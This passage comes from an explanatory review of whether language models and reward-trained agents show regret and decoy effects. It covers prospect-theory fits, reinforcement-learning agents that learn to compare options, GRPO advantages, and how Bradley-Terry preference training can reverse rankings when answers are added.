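| People | −0.24 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.53 |

Prospect theory fitted better in every case and always had a lower average squared error. The best-fitting regret equations also don't look much like regret. For five of the seven models, α was about zero on the described gambles, so the added term depends only on which gamble pays more and not on how much more, which is closer to counting wins.

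The result is still weak evidence that the models lack regret. The experiment used only three pairs of gambles, each offered once as gains and once as losses:

- a 33% chance of $100, or a 34% chance of $96
- an 80% chance of $5,000, or $3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of $7, or a 20% chance of $4

That makes six different questions, and the prospect theory equation has four adjustable numbers, so a close fit is not very surprising. Every question had only two options, so the experiment also couldn't test whether regret makes the choice between two options depend on what else is offered.

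A more basic problem is that the prompts never specified how the outcomes of the two gambles were linked. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) notes that regret theory requires comparing outcomes state by state, and that the usual convention is to treat the gambles as independent draws. A model might follow that convention, link the outcomes in some other way, or make no state-by-state comparison at all.

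The assumption can reverse the prediction. Suppose regret over the $100 and $96 gambles grows with the square of the amount missed. If the draws are independent, someone who takes the $96 gamble has a 22% chance of missing $100, and someone who takes the $100 gamble has a 23% chance of missing $96. Squaring the amounts slightly more than offsets the difference in probability, so regret favours the $100 gamble. If instead a single ticket numbered 1 to 100 decides both, the $100 gamble might pay on tickets 1 to 33 and the $96 gamble on tickets 1 to 34. Someone who takes the $96 gamble then risks missing only $4, while someone who takes the $100 gamble has a 1% chance of missing $96. The predicted choice is now the $96 gamble, unless regret is very weak.

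The way the equation was fitted may also have put it at a disadvantage. If κ is zero and the outcomes are paired consistently, the equation only compares average payoffs. The three reasoning models in the table (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) nearly did the same. Their choices had a correlation of at least 0.86 with those of an ideal chooser who always takes the higher average. The equation should therefore fit these models well even if they have no regret.

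One possible reason it didn't is that Ge and colleagues divided all payoffs by the largest in the batch and capped λ at 1,000. If a batch included the $5,000 gamble, the 10-cent difference in average payoff between the two smallest gambles would have had almost no effect on the equation's predictions. The same scaling applied to prospect theory, but it had one more adjustable number and a value curve that could partly make up for it.

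The regret equation fitted people's choices about as badly as it fitted GPT-4.1's, even though regret theory was designed to explain how people choose. Either regret played little part in these particular choices, or the experiment could not detect it.

Prospect theory beat regret, but that doesn't make it a good account of language models in general. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped the preferences of Gemma 2 (9B) across many three-outcome gambles and found that neither prospect theory with fixed settings nor standard expected utility theory captured the overall pattern.

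### What models report about feelings

Language models readily express regret in text. *The Compositional Architecture of Regret in Large Language Models* (2025) defines regret in a model by such statements, in which the model expresses regret about an earlier answer after receiving new information. These statements don't show whether anything like regret affects the model's choices.

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) compared what models report about feelings with what they choose. They asked nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to rate how winning or losing amounts from £0.20 to £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The models also chose between sure amounts and 50–50 gambles over the same range.

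When the models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, they often gave strong ratings even to small amounts, and larger amounts raised the ratings only a little. Eight of the nine models generally rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains about +50 and large losses about −25. A chooser who weighed outcomes this way would accept many bad bets, but Gemini and four other models took the gamble in at most 10% of the cases where its average payoff was lower than the sure amount.

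Marks and Vollberg then tested whether the ratings explained choices better than money did, and found that they did not reliably do so. For two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, they fitted a curve to each simulated participant's ratings, used it to value the options, and compared the predictions with those of equations based on money alone. The ratings did better in only one condition of the gambling task, in which Kimi saw its own earlier ratings and choices in the prompt. In that condition, they predicted choices better than equations that treated all the simulated participants alike, but not better than prospect theory fitted to each participant separately.

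The ratings depended on what else was in the prompt. When the two models rated all the outcomes together, the ratings became almost exactly proportional to the amounts, and the extra intensity of gains disappeared in GPT-5 nano and reversed slightly in Kimi. A choice always puts at least two outcomes side by side, which may be why the imbalance seen in separate ratings hardly affected the choices. So the mismatch between ratings and choices doesn't prove that models keep feelings and decisions separate.

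Marks and Vollberg had earlier tested a base model, Llama 3.1 (405B), which had been through pretraining only. It also rated gains more intensely than losses, at about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing £5. The imbalance is therefore unlikely to come entirely from later training, and may arise partly because people use positive words more often than negative ones. Marks and Vollberg treat this result as preliminary because it comes from one model, tested with slightly different prompts, and the provider withdrew the model before they could repeat the test.

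The models rated only outcomes they received, so none of these ratings measured regret. A rating for winning £5 doesn't show how it would feel to win £5 after turning down a gamble that paid £12. To study regret with this method, a researcher would have to hold the winnings at £5, vary what the rejected gamble paid, and check whether the change in the ratings predicts which gamble the model takes.

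## Agents trained on reward: when comparing options pays

An agent trained only to earn reward has no built-in regret or other concern about the options it passes up, but it may still learn to compare its options if that helps it find the best one.

### When the agent knows every value

Suppose an agent's reward depends only on the item it takes, and it knows the reward for each item. If A gives a reward of 10 and B gives 8, it should take A. Adding C, which gives 6, doesn't change the rewards for A and B, so an agent that switched to B would lose 2. Under the best policy, adding an inferior item can therefore change the choice only if the top items are exactly tied. If A and B both give 10, an agent can choose between them based on whether C is present and lose nothing, so training on reward would not remove the habit. Decoy experiments usually rely on near-ties, where an agent loses the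 least reward if the decoy changes its choice.

Agents in training usually choose with some randomness so that they explore, and the type of randomness matters. An epsilon-greedy agent takes the option it currently values most, except in a small share of choices, when it picks at random from the whole menu. If that share is 10%, an agent offered A and B (worth 10 and 8) picks A 95% of the time and B 5%, odds of 19 to 1. If the menu also includes C, worth less than A, the agent picks A 93.3% of the time and B 3.3%, odds of 28 to 1. The agent therefore violates IIA, but not regularity, even though it knows every option's value.

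A softmax agent turns the values of its options into probabilities with the same formula that is used for logits, so the odds between two options stay the same when other options are added or removed, as IIA requires. Training can produce a softmax policy by adding an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for being unpredictable. Pitis (2026) proves in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that with three or more options, softmax is the only rule that always makes better options likelier and bases the odds between two options only on the difference in their values. But Pitis cautions that IIA is a poor requirement when options resemble each other, like the red and blue buses.

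Menu dependence can also come from the way an agent combines several rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes an agent that can divert a runaway trolley to reduce harm. The agent combines two moral theories, utilitarianism and deontology, by variance voting, which rescales each theory's scores by how widely they vary. Adding a "doomsday" action that would harm many people often switched the agent from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, even though it never chose doomsday.

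The rescaling caused the change. Suppose utilitarianism scores doing nothing at −5 and diverting the trolley at −1. The standard deviation of those scores is 2, so the gap of 4 between them is 2 standard deviations. Adding the doomsday action with a score of −300 raises the standard deviation to about 140, and the same gap is then only 0.03 standard deviations. The doomsday action increased the spread of the utilitarian scores more than that of the deontological ones, so utilitarianism lost influence over the choice between the remaining actions.

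### Why comparisons help when values are uncertain

Comparisons become useful when an agent is unsure what its options are worth. Suppose a target, a competitor and a decoy have values drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the agent can't see them. Each is worth 1/2 on average. If the agent then learns that the target is worth more than the decoy, the target's average rises to 2/3, because the larger of two such draws is below x only if both are, which has probability x². The competitor's average is still 1/2, so the agent should take the target.

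Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, give a more general version of this argument. The values of the target, competitor and decoy can be ordered in six equally likely ways. The target beats the decoy in three of them, and in two of those three it also beats the competitor. So once the agent knows that the target beats the decoy, the probability that it also beats the competitor rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This holds for any distribution, as long as the values are independent draws from it and never tie.

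The better the agent already knows the values, the less it learns from a comparison, and if it knows them exactly, it learns nothing. If the agent knows that the target and the competitor each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, learning that the target beats the decoy raises the target's average value only from 0.5 to about 0.507. That increase is enough to break a tie but would rarely outweigh other evidence.

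The argument also depends on where the decoy comes from. If a seller makes a decoy by copying the target and worsening it, the target will beat the decoy however good or bad the target is, so the comparison gives no evidence of the target's quality. An agent that learned to trust comparisons among randomly drawn options would be wrong to trust this one.

### An agent that pays to look

Chen, Chang and Howes (2021), in *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making*, tested whether an agent would learn to use comparisons from reward alone. In each task, the agent had to choose one of three gambles, each with a randomly drawn probability of winning and a randomly drawn prize. It could not see these numbers directly and had 12 possible actions:

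- six comparisons, each showing which of two gambles had the higher probability or the larger prize, with occasional errors
- three calculations, each giving a noisy estimate of one gamble's expected value
- three final choices, one for each gamble

The agent lost points for each calculation or comparison it made. Its final choice earned +1 if it picked the gamble with the highest expected value and −1 otherwise, so a right choice was worth 2 points more than a wrong one. In the settings that Chen and colleagues fitted to human choices, each calculation deducted 0.1 points and each comparison 0.01. One more calculation before choosing was therefore worthwhile only if it raised the chance of being right by more than 5 percentage points, and one more comparison only if it raised that chance by more than 0.5 percentage points.

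They trained one agent that could both calculate and compare, one that could only calculate, and one that could only compare. They measured the average expected value of the gambles each agent picked. Picking at random would average about 9.8, and always picking the best gamble would average 16.29. All three agents came close to 16.29 without noise and did worse as noise increased. The agent with both abilities had the highest average at every noise level.

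This agent could ignore whichever kind of information was less useful, so some advantage was to be expected. Still, its higher earnings show that comparisons supplied information that the noisy calculations did not. The agent's record had only one place for each calculation, so the calculation-only agent apparently couldn't average repeated estimates of the same gamble, which would also have reduced noise.

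Chen and colleagues then gave the agent with both abilities decoy tasks from Douglas Wedell's experiment on people. In one, the main gambles were an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, each worth about $10 on average. The decoy for the first was a 78% chance of $10, and the decoy for the second was a 62% chance of $13. In three sets of tasks, whose decoys had slightly different odds or prizes, the agent chose the gamble the decoy favoured more often than the other main gamble. The effect vanished in a fourth set, where the decoy had a smaller prize than both main gambles and favoured neither, so adding a third gamble was not enough to cause it. People showed the same pattern.

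The agent always chose from three gambles, so the experiment did not test regularity. The agent did violate IIA, because the odds of it choosing one main gamble over the other depended on which of them the decoy resembled. The target and the competitor were worth almost the same in these tests, so favouring the target had little effect on the agent's reward. The agent earned extra reward by comparing options during training, where the gambles were drawn at random.

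The agent compared options mainly when calculation had left the best gamble unclear. In both random and decoy tasks, it usually began by calculating the value of all three gambles. At the fourth step, it made a final choice in 55% of random tasks and a comparison in only 20%. In decoy tasks, it compared two prizes at that step 92% of the time. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* uses a different theory to make a similar prediction, that a decoy changes the choice between two options only when they are hard to compare.

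More noise in the calculations strengthened the attraction effect, while more errors in the comparisons weakened it. In an earlier version of the study, *Implications of Human Irrationality for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Chen and colleagues also counted the agent's actions. The agent calculated less and compared more when calculations became noisier, and it calculated more and compared less when comparisons became less reliable. Raising the penalty for both actions made it gather less information, which also weakened the effect.

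The agent showed attraction, compromise and similarity effects with a single learned policy. But Chen and colleagues had adjusted the noise and costs until its choices resembled people's, so this shows only that an agent trained this way can produce all three effects. The attraction effect ranged from zero to more than 0.43 depending on the settings, compared with averages of 0.14 and 0.17 in two experiments on people.

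### What happens without the noise

The experiment built on the 2016 analysis by Howes and colleagues, which used the same two kinds of information but no learning. They simulated between one and fifty billion sets of gambles to find the average true value of each gamble given every possible combination of noisy calculations and comparisons. Their model then picked the gamble with the highest average. It received all the information at once and without penalty, whereas the agent in the later experiment had to learn which information was worth the penalty for getting it.

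The analysis gives the clearest evidence that noise causes the effect. The model never reversed its preference when its calculations were exact, and reversals became more common as the calculations became noisier. Like people and the trained agent, it showed no effect when the decoy favoured neither gamble. Reversals also became rarer when the model assumed that a higher probability almost always came with a smaller prize, and they disappeared as that relationship became nearly perfect.

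*Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* (Baker, Griffith and Lepora, 2022) simulates a decision-maker that gathers noisy evidence until it is confident enough to choose, and that loses reward for delays and mistakes. Its degrees of belief in the options must add up to one, so evidence about one option changes its confidence in the others. With decision rules tuned to maximise reward, this model also violated IIA and regularity.

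The noise argument does not explain every decoy effect. An unavailable option that is better than the target should make the target look worse, because losing a comparison is evidence that its value is lower. In the example with values from 0 to 1, it would lower the target's average value from 1/2 to 1/3. Howes and colleagues' model chose the target less often when they added such an option. Some people choosing between gambles did the same, but people choosing between consumer products often did the opposite. In Valkanova and Yordanov's hiring experiment, adding a better candidate who could not take the job also often made GPT models more likely to choose the target.

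### Menus unlike those in training

Reward training adjusts an agent's behaviour only on the menus it encounters in training. Two policies can earn the same reward on all of those menus and still behave differently on others. Suppose one gamble in every training menu has both the highest probability and the largest prize. An agent could earn full reward by multiplying each gamble's probability by its prize, or by counting how many comparisons each gamble wins.

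The two methods lead to different choices on Wedell's gambles. An 83% chance of $12 wins on probability and a 67% chance of $15 wins on amount, so an agent that counts wins is indifferent between them. Adding a 78% chance of $10 gives the first gamble two more wins and the second one more. The agent now prefers the first gamble by three wins to two, which is an attraction effect. The effect comes from a shortcut that the agent learned and its training never penalised. Noise plays no part, because the agent sees every number exactly.

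Many agents can't accept a new option at all. The agent trained by Chen and colleagues had no action for choosing a fourth gamble. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) discusses this problem in systems that recommend items from a changing catalogue, where it is unclear how a learned policy should adapt to new actions. It proposes that the agent learn how actions relate to one another and then match its decision to whatever is available. This allows options to be added without changing the size of the policy, but doesn't guarantee that the relative odds of choosing the old options stay the same.

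Recent work shows that agents can transfer what they learn to some new sets of options. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang, 2026) used reward to train 20 simulated neural networks on five choice tasks, one of which had three options. The networks received the quantities and probabilities directly, with a little noise, and learned from reward what each type of good was worth. They picked the highest-value offer in more than 90% of trials, but training continued until they reached that standard, so the result shows that the tasks were learnable, not that reward training always works this well.

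Tests on unfamiliar tasks had mixed results. Networks trained only on three-option menus could immediately handle two-option ones, but networks trained only on two offers shown together failed when the offers appeared one after the other, because they had never learned to hold the first in memory. Another ten networks were trained on offers in which quantity and probability never varied together. They still chose accurately when both varied, which suggests that they had learned something close to multiplication rather than a simpler shortcut.

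Battista and colleagues did not test decoys. The formula they fitted to the three-option choices assumes IIA, so the fit could not have revealed a decoy effect. The networks' accuracy does not rule one out either, because a network can pick the best offer more than 90% of the time and still be influenced by a third offer when two are close in value.

### Scoring answers against each other

One way of training language models on reward compares answers explicitly. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a scorer rates each one. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the formula that turns the score rᵢ of answer i into a training signal, called its advantage:

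Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A separate penalty discourages the model from moving too far from an earlier version of itself. Suppose the model writes four answers, and a checker gives 1 to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one.

| Group of four answers | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
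|---|---|---|
| One right, three wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Two right, two wrong | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Three right, one wrong | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| All right or all wrong | 0 | 0 |

Training therefore reinforces the same right answer more strongly when the other answers in its group are worse. The model writes each answer without seeing the others, and they are absent when someone later uses it, so this is not menu dependence. Training changes how likely the model is to give each answer to a given prompt. If the prompt lists products and the checker rewards the same product whether or not the list includes a decoy, training pushes the model towards that product in both cases.

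Subtracting the group's mean also leaves the average direction of training unchanged. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so giving every answer the same bonus can't make all of them more likely, and the bonus's effects cancel out on average. Vojnovic and Yun describe the subtraction as a standard way to reduce random variation in training.

Dividing by the standard deviation can matter more. If the scorer always gives the same answer the same score, a better answer gets a higher advantage than a worse one, whatever else is in the group. But this can fail when scores are random. Vojnovic and Yun show that in a group of two, the higher-scoring answer gets +1 and the lower-scoring one gets −1, however large the gap between their scores.

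Suppose answer X always scores 6, while answer Y scores 7 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 5.6. In a pair, the higher-scoring answer gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. When X and Y are paired, Y averages +0.6 and X averages −0.6, so training favours Y despite its lower average score. Now suppose the model mostly writes a poor answer, Z, which always scores 1. Paired with Z, X always gets +1 and Y averages +0.6, so training favours X. The favoured answer therefore depends on what else the model tends to write during training. This problem disappears in very large groups, where the mean and standard deviation barely change between groups, so an answer's average advantage depends on its average score.

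## Agents trained on stated preferences: what comparisons between answers teach

Most preference training uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn judges' choices between answers into scores. The scores always satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but which answer scores highest can still depend on which answers the judges compared.

### One score for each answer

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer to a prompt a score, r. The chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

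P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the odds of A beating B are about 2.7 to 1. If C scores 0, the odds of B beating C are also about 2.7 to 1, and the odds of A beating C must be the product of the two, about 7.4 to 1. The first two comparisons therefore determine the third, even if no judge ever compares A with C.

For a longer list, the formula becomes a softmax of the scores, so the odds of A over B are the same on every list that contains both, as IIA requires.

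According to Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, developers who use this formula assume that each answer has a fixed true value and that each judge adds a personal bias to it. They also assume that the difference between a judge's biases towards two answers follows a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, judges disagree because they observe the same value with noise, not because they want different things.

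In preference training, a given answer also usually appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public ranking of 130 chatbots, which drew on more than 1.7 million comparisons. With so few comparisons per answer, developers train a neural network to predict an answer's score from its text. They can then score answers that no judge has seen.

### Two ways to use the scores

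In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to reduce −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer) across all the comparisons. This loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred answer one point lower. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the version they started from.

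Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the solution to that second step. If π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of writing answer y, the best policy has probabilities

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β turns a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. If the reference model is equally likely to write two answers whose scores differ by 0.4, and β is 0.1, the trained model favours the better one by about 55 to 1.

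Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model by solving the same equation for r:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from another. Developers can then train the language model directly on the comparisons. An answer's score now measures how much more likely the model has become to write it. DPO therefore makes the same assumption about judges as a Bradley-Terry reward model.

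### Dog, cat and feline

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that this assumption is wrong for text because almost any answer has near-equivalents. In their example, which works like the buses and the taxi, half of all people prefer dogs, half prefer cats, and a model has to guess someone's favourite pet. Adding "feline" to the answers "dog" and "cat" splits only the cat lovers, so "dog" keeps its 50%. A Bradley-Terry model with equal scores predicts a third for each answer, which is too low for "dog".

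The error can reverse what a model learns. Suppose 60% of judges prefer one kind of answer, 40% prefer another, and no judge cares about differences within a kind. The judges choose from three answers, two of them of the more popular kind. Those two get 30% of the choices each, and the third gets 40%. To reproduce these shares, the formula must give the third answer a higher score than the other two, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. Training then pushes the model towards the kind of answer that only a minority of judges prefer. If the judges had seen one answer of each kind, the shares would have been 60% and 40%, and the more popular kind would have scored higher.

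Xu and colleagues prove a general condition for this failure when a reward model gives each kind of answer a single score. With enough data, training fails if, on lists that contain both kinds, the popular kind makes up a larger share of the answers than of the judges' choices. Each kind makes up half the answers in a mixed pair, so training on pairs doesn't fail this way when a majority of judges prefer the popular kind. Training can fail with longer lists. If 60% of judges prefer the popular kind, and each list has four answers from a model that writes that kind 80% of the time, the popular kind makes up 66% of the answers on mixed lists, so training fails.

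The incentive is perverse because the more often the starting model already writes what most judges want, the more those answers split the vote.

Xu and colleagues also tested this on a reward model built from PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model. The one prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and the answers came from GPT-3.5 (usually short) and GPT-4 (usually more informative). GPT-4 also simulated the judges, choosing a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. After training on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. After training on lists with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did so in fewer than half and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. This happened because the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, getting about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%.

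Most preference training uses pairs, and Xu and colleagues say the flaw is not pronounced in that case. They suggest converting choices from longer lists into pairs, but how the choices are converted matters. If a developer counts the chosen answer as beating each of the others, the less popular answer in the 30–30–40 example beats each rival in 40% of choices and loses to it in 30%, so it still comes out ahead. Full rankings avoid this, because 60% of the judges place both popular answers above the less popular one. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, developers often collect rankings and split them into pairs.

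Some methods can go wrong even when judges compare only two answers at a time. Inclusive learning, which tries to reflect the whole range of judges' preferences, uses the log of an answer's probability as its score. Suppose 60% of judges prefer an idea with 10 equally good wordings, and 40% prefer one with 100. To match the judges, each wording of the first idea must be 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. The first idea then gets only 15/115 of the probability, or 13%, although most judges prefer it. Xu and colleagues suggest that this would bias such methods towards long answers, since there are more ways to word them.

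### A third answer that reverses the result

Adding an answer to the data can also change the winner when judges only compare pairs. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an example in which 60% of judges rank blue over red over green, and 40% rank red over green over blue.

If the data contain only R and B, B wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. Adding G doesn't change any judge's preference between R and B, but every judge prefers R to G, while only 60% prefer B to G. R's average win rate against the other two is then (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7, which is higher than B's, (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6.

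Maura-Rivero and colleagues generated 2,048 comparisons from these preferences and used them to train Gemma 2 (2B), a small Google model that had only been pretrained. Standard RLHF produced a model that almost always answered "blue" when the comparisons covered only R and B, and almost always "red" when they included G.

G resembles a decoy for R, because every judge ranks it below R but some rank it above B. But no judge shows an attraction effect, since each has one fixed ranking. The reversal comes entirely from how training combines their judgements.

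### How the scores can obey IIA and still change

Halpern and colleagues explain the reversal with a theorem about Bradley-Terry scores. With unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer, the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate against the answers in the data. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences, call this rule the Borda count. The fitted scores also reproduce each answer's average win rate exactly, though they can get individual pairs wrong.

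Solving the equations for the colour example, with each pair equally common, gives these results.

| Comparison | Judges | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| R beats B | 40% | 58% |
| R beats G | 100% | 82% |
| B beats G | 60% | 78% |

R's two fitted chances average 70% and B's average 60%, as they should. But R loses to B and does better than B against G, which the formula can't represent, so it wrongly predicts that R beats B.

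Once training has fixed these scores, they satisfy IIA, so the odds of R over B are about 1.36 to 1 on any list that contains both. Without G in the training data, the odds would have been 0.67 to 1. IIA as defined here applies when the list of answers changes but the scores stay fixed. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the same name for a different condition from voting theory, under which the collective choice between R and B may depend only on how each person ranks those two. Bradley-Terry training satisfies the first condition but violates the second.

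The size of the effect depends on how often G appears. If developers draw answers at random for comparison, R overtakes B once G makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn. Paraphrases of G can raise its share above a fifth. With five versions of R, four of B and one of G, B comes out ahead of R. Adding three more versions of G puts R ahead, although the judges have learned nothing new. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but developers must first decide how to measure closeness.

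Real reward models are less predictable than the theorem implies, because a neural network can't adjust each score separately. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can give the lower score to an answer that every judge prefers.

It is also debatable whether "red" is the wrong answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues think so because a majority of judges put blue first, but 40% put blue last and none put red last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour compromises like red over answers that divide people.

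### Menus inside a prompt

None of this predicts whether the trained model will choose differently when a user adds an option to a list. A reward model scores an answer given a prompt, and the list is part of the prompt, so adding an option changes the prompt. As with softmax, the guarantee holds only within a single prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula does not limit how the gap between the scores for "Emerson" and "Panasonic" changes when a user adds a third oven.

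A reward model could therefore fit the formula perfectly and still reward a decoy effect. The same is true of DPO, since it compares probabilities within one prompt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both trained on preferences, showed decoy effects in Valkanova and Yordanov's hiring test, which is compatible with the formula but doesn't follow from it.

The colour experiment didn't test this either. In every run, the model was prompted to choose from red, blue and green, and only the training comparisons changed. The experiment therefore compared models with different training, not one model's choices from different sets of options.

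### Whether judges' context effects could carry over

If context influences judges, it could change what a model prefers without making the model itself sensitive to the set of options it faces. Suppose judges choose from three answers, and a poor answer makes A look better than B. A gets a higher score, so the trained model writes A more often, even when the poor answer is absent.

For a model to learn the attraction effect from comparisons between answers, the extra option has to be in the training prompts. Suppose users ask which of three wines to buy, and judges compare an answer that recommends wine A with one that recommends wine B. If a decoy wine in the prompt makes the judges favour A, the reward model can learn to score A higher whenever such a wine is listed. A model trained on those scores could then show the attraction effect. It is unclear whether anyone has tested this by training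 a model on such judgements.

There is better evidence that judgements of AI answers depart from Bradley-Terry. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. When the two were versions of the same model, the log odds of the stronger version winning were 1.37 times what the formula predicts, which turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. For different sizes of the same generation of models, the figure was 1.26. One explanation is that similar answers share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so the few remaining differences decide the vote.

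Each Arena vote compares only two answers, so these data can't show how a third would affect the choice. Bakshi and colleagues therefore gave four AI judges lists of three answers, in which the third came either from a model closely related to one of the other two or from an unrelated model of similar strength. The related model's answer drew votes mainly from the model it was related to, as the similarity effect predicts. When the researchers pooled all prompts, the odds of judges choosing that model's answer over the remaining one fell by about 10%. Within individual prompts, the average shift was only about 3% and could have been zero, though two of the four judges showed a clear effect. Part of the pooled result may therefore come from related models doing well on the same prompts.

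The evidence from people is more limited. Bakshi and colleagues also examined ratings by 1,396 people who saw two to four answers on one screen. The similarity effect was clear for only one pair of related models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

It is unresolved whether any of this distorts reward models. Developers often ask judges to compare two answers from the same model, which should be especially similar. In 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, pairs from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as the reference pairs, which compared a human summary with a model's. But in the part of the data intended for training, the figure was 1.02, which is consistent with no effect. Bakshi and colleagues consider the test inconclusive.

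*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tests whether human judges notice when researchers secretly swap their stated preferences. It argues that the context in which judges give their preferences may shape the training signal in ways that current safeguards miss. This concerns how stable judgements are in general, not the effect of a third option.

### Methods that drop the formula

Several methods replace Bradley-Terry or change the data that go into it. In the colour example, some of them still put red first.

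| Method | Ranked first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model or DPO | R | ranking depends on which answers judges compare |
| Classifier that predicts whether an answer wins | R | same dependence |
| Majority vote on each pair, then Bradley-Terry | B | needs several judges per pair and ignores the size of the majority |
| Nash learning | B | needs a model of pairwise preferences and training against rival policies |
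| Separate reward models for groups of judges | B for one group, R for the other | needs more data from each judge and a rule for combining or choosing models |

Sun and colleagues propose the classifier because a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. But an answer's chance of winning is its average win rate against the answers that judges compared it with. In the colour data, that average is still 70% for R and 60% for B.

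Identity preference optimisation (IPO) changes DPO's loss to aim for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Raheja and Pochhi explain that this reduces overfitting when judges always agree. IPO doesn't solve the problem with longer lists. Xu and colleagues say the whole family of methods that includes IPO and DPO fails there in the same way. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) removes the explicit comparison by using only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer, but these labels can't show which of two good answers is better.

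Nash learning makes a larger change by looking for a policy whose answers judges would prefer at least half the time against those of any other policy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma with a method of this kind, and it chose blue whether or not the data included green. They also tried three equal groups of judges whose majority preferences had each colour beating one rival and losing to the other. Standard RLHF settled on a single colour, while the Nash-style method gave each colour about a third of the time.

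Extra answers can change even Nash learning's solution. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of an answer don't, but near-copies can, however close they are. The practical gain from Nash learning may also be small. When Bakshi and colleagues fitted the Arena votes with a model that allows circular preferences, it predicted new votes barely better than Bradley-Terry did. But those votes compare whole chatbots across many prompts, so circular preferences among the answers to a single prompt might not show up.

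## What changes at each stage of training

The Bradley-Terry formula does not determine how a trained model will respond when a user adds an option to a list. To find out, researchers have to test copies of the same model from before and after each stage of training. Few have done this with added options. Most of the relevant experiments changed something else in the prompt, such as the order of two gambles or the reason given for a purchase.

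### Decoys before and after tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested three families of models for decoy effects. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, DaVinci was only pretrained. DaVinci-002 was also instruction-tuned, a form of supervised fine-tuning, and DaVinci-003 was then trained with RLHF as well. The other two comparisons, T5 (11B) against Flan-T5 and Mistral 7B against Mistral-Instruct, covered only instruction tuning.

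Each model chose between brands of frying pan, phone, car or property, described by a price and a quality rating. In one example, Brand 1 cost $130 and was rated 40, while Brand 2 cost $350 and was rated 60. The decoy, Brand 3, matched Brand 2's rating but cost $438. The researchers used four wordings and every order of the options, which gave 432 prompts without a decoy and 5,184 with one.

Their bias score is the share of prompts in which the model chose the target when the decoy was present, minus the share when the decoy was absent. A score above zero therefore indicates the strong version of the attraction effect.

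| Model | Training after pretraining | Score when the target was the dearer brand | Score when the target was the cheaper brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci | none | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 | instruction tuning | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 | instruction tuning and RLHF | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | none | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | instruction tuning | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral | none | 0.03 | −0.05 |
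| Mistral-Instruct | instruction tuning | 0.24 | −0.03 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces biases or amplifies existing ones. The decoy scores only partly support this. Three of the eight scores for tuned models were above zero, and no tuned model showed the decoy effect for both the more expensive and the cheaper target.

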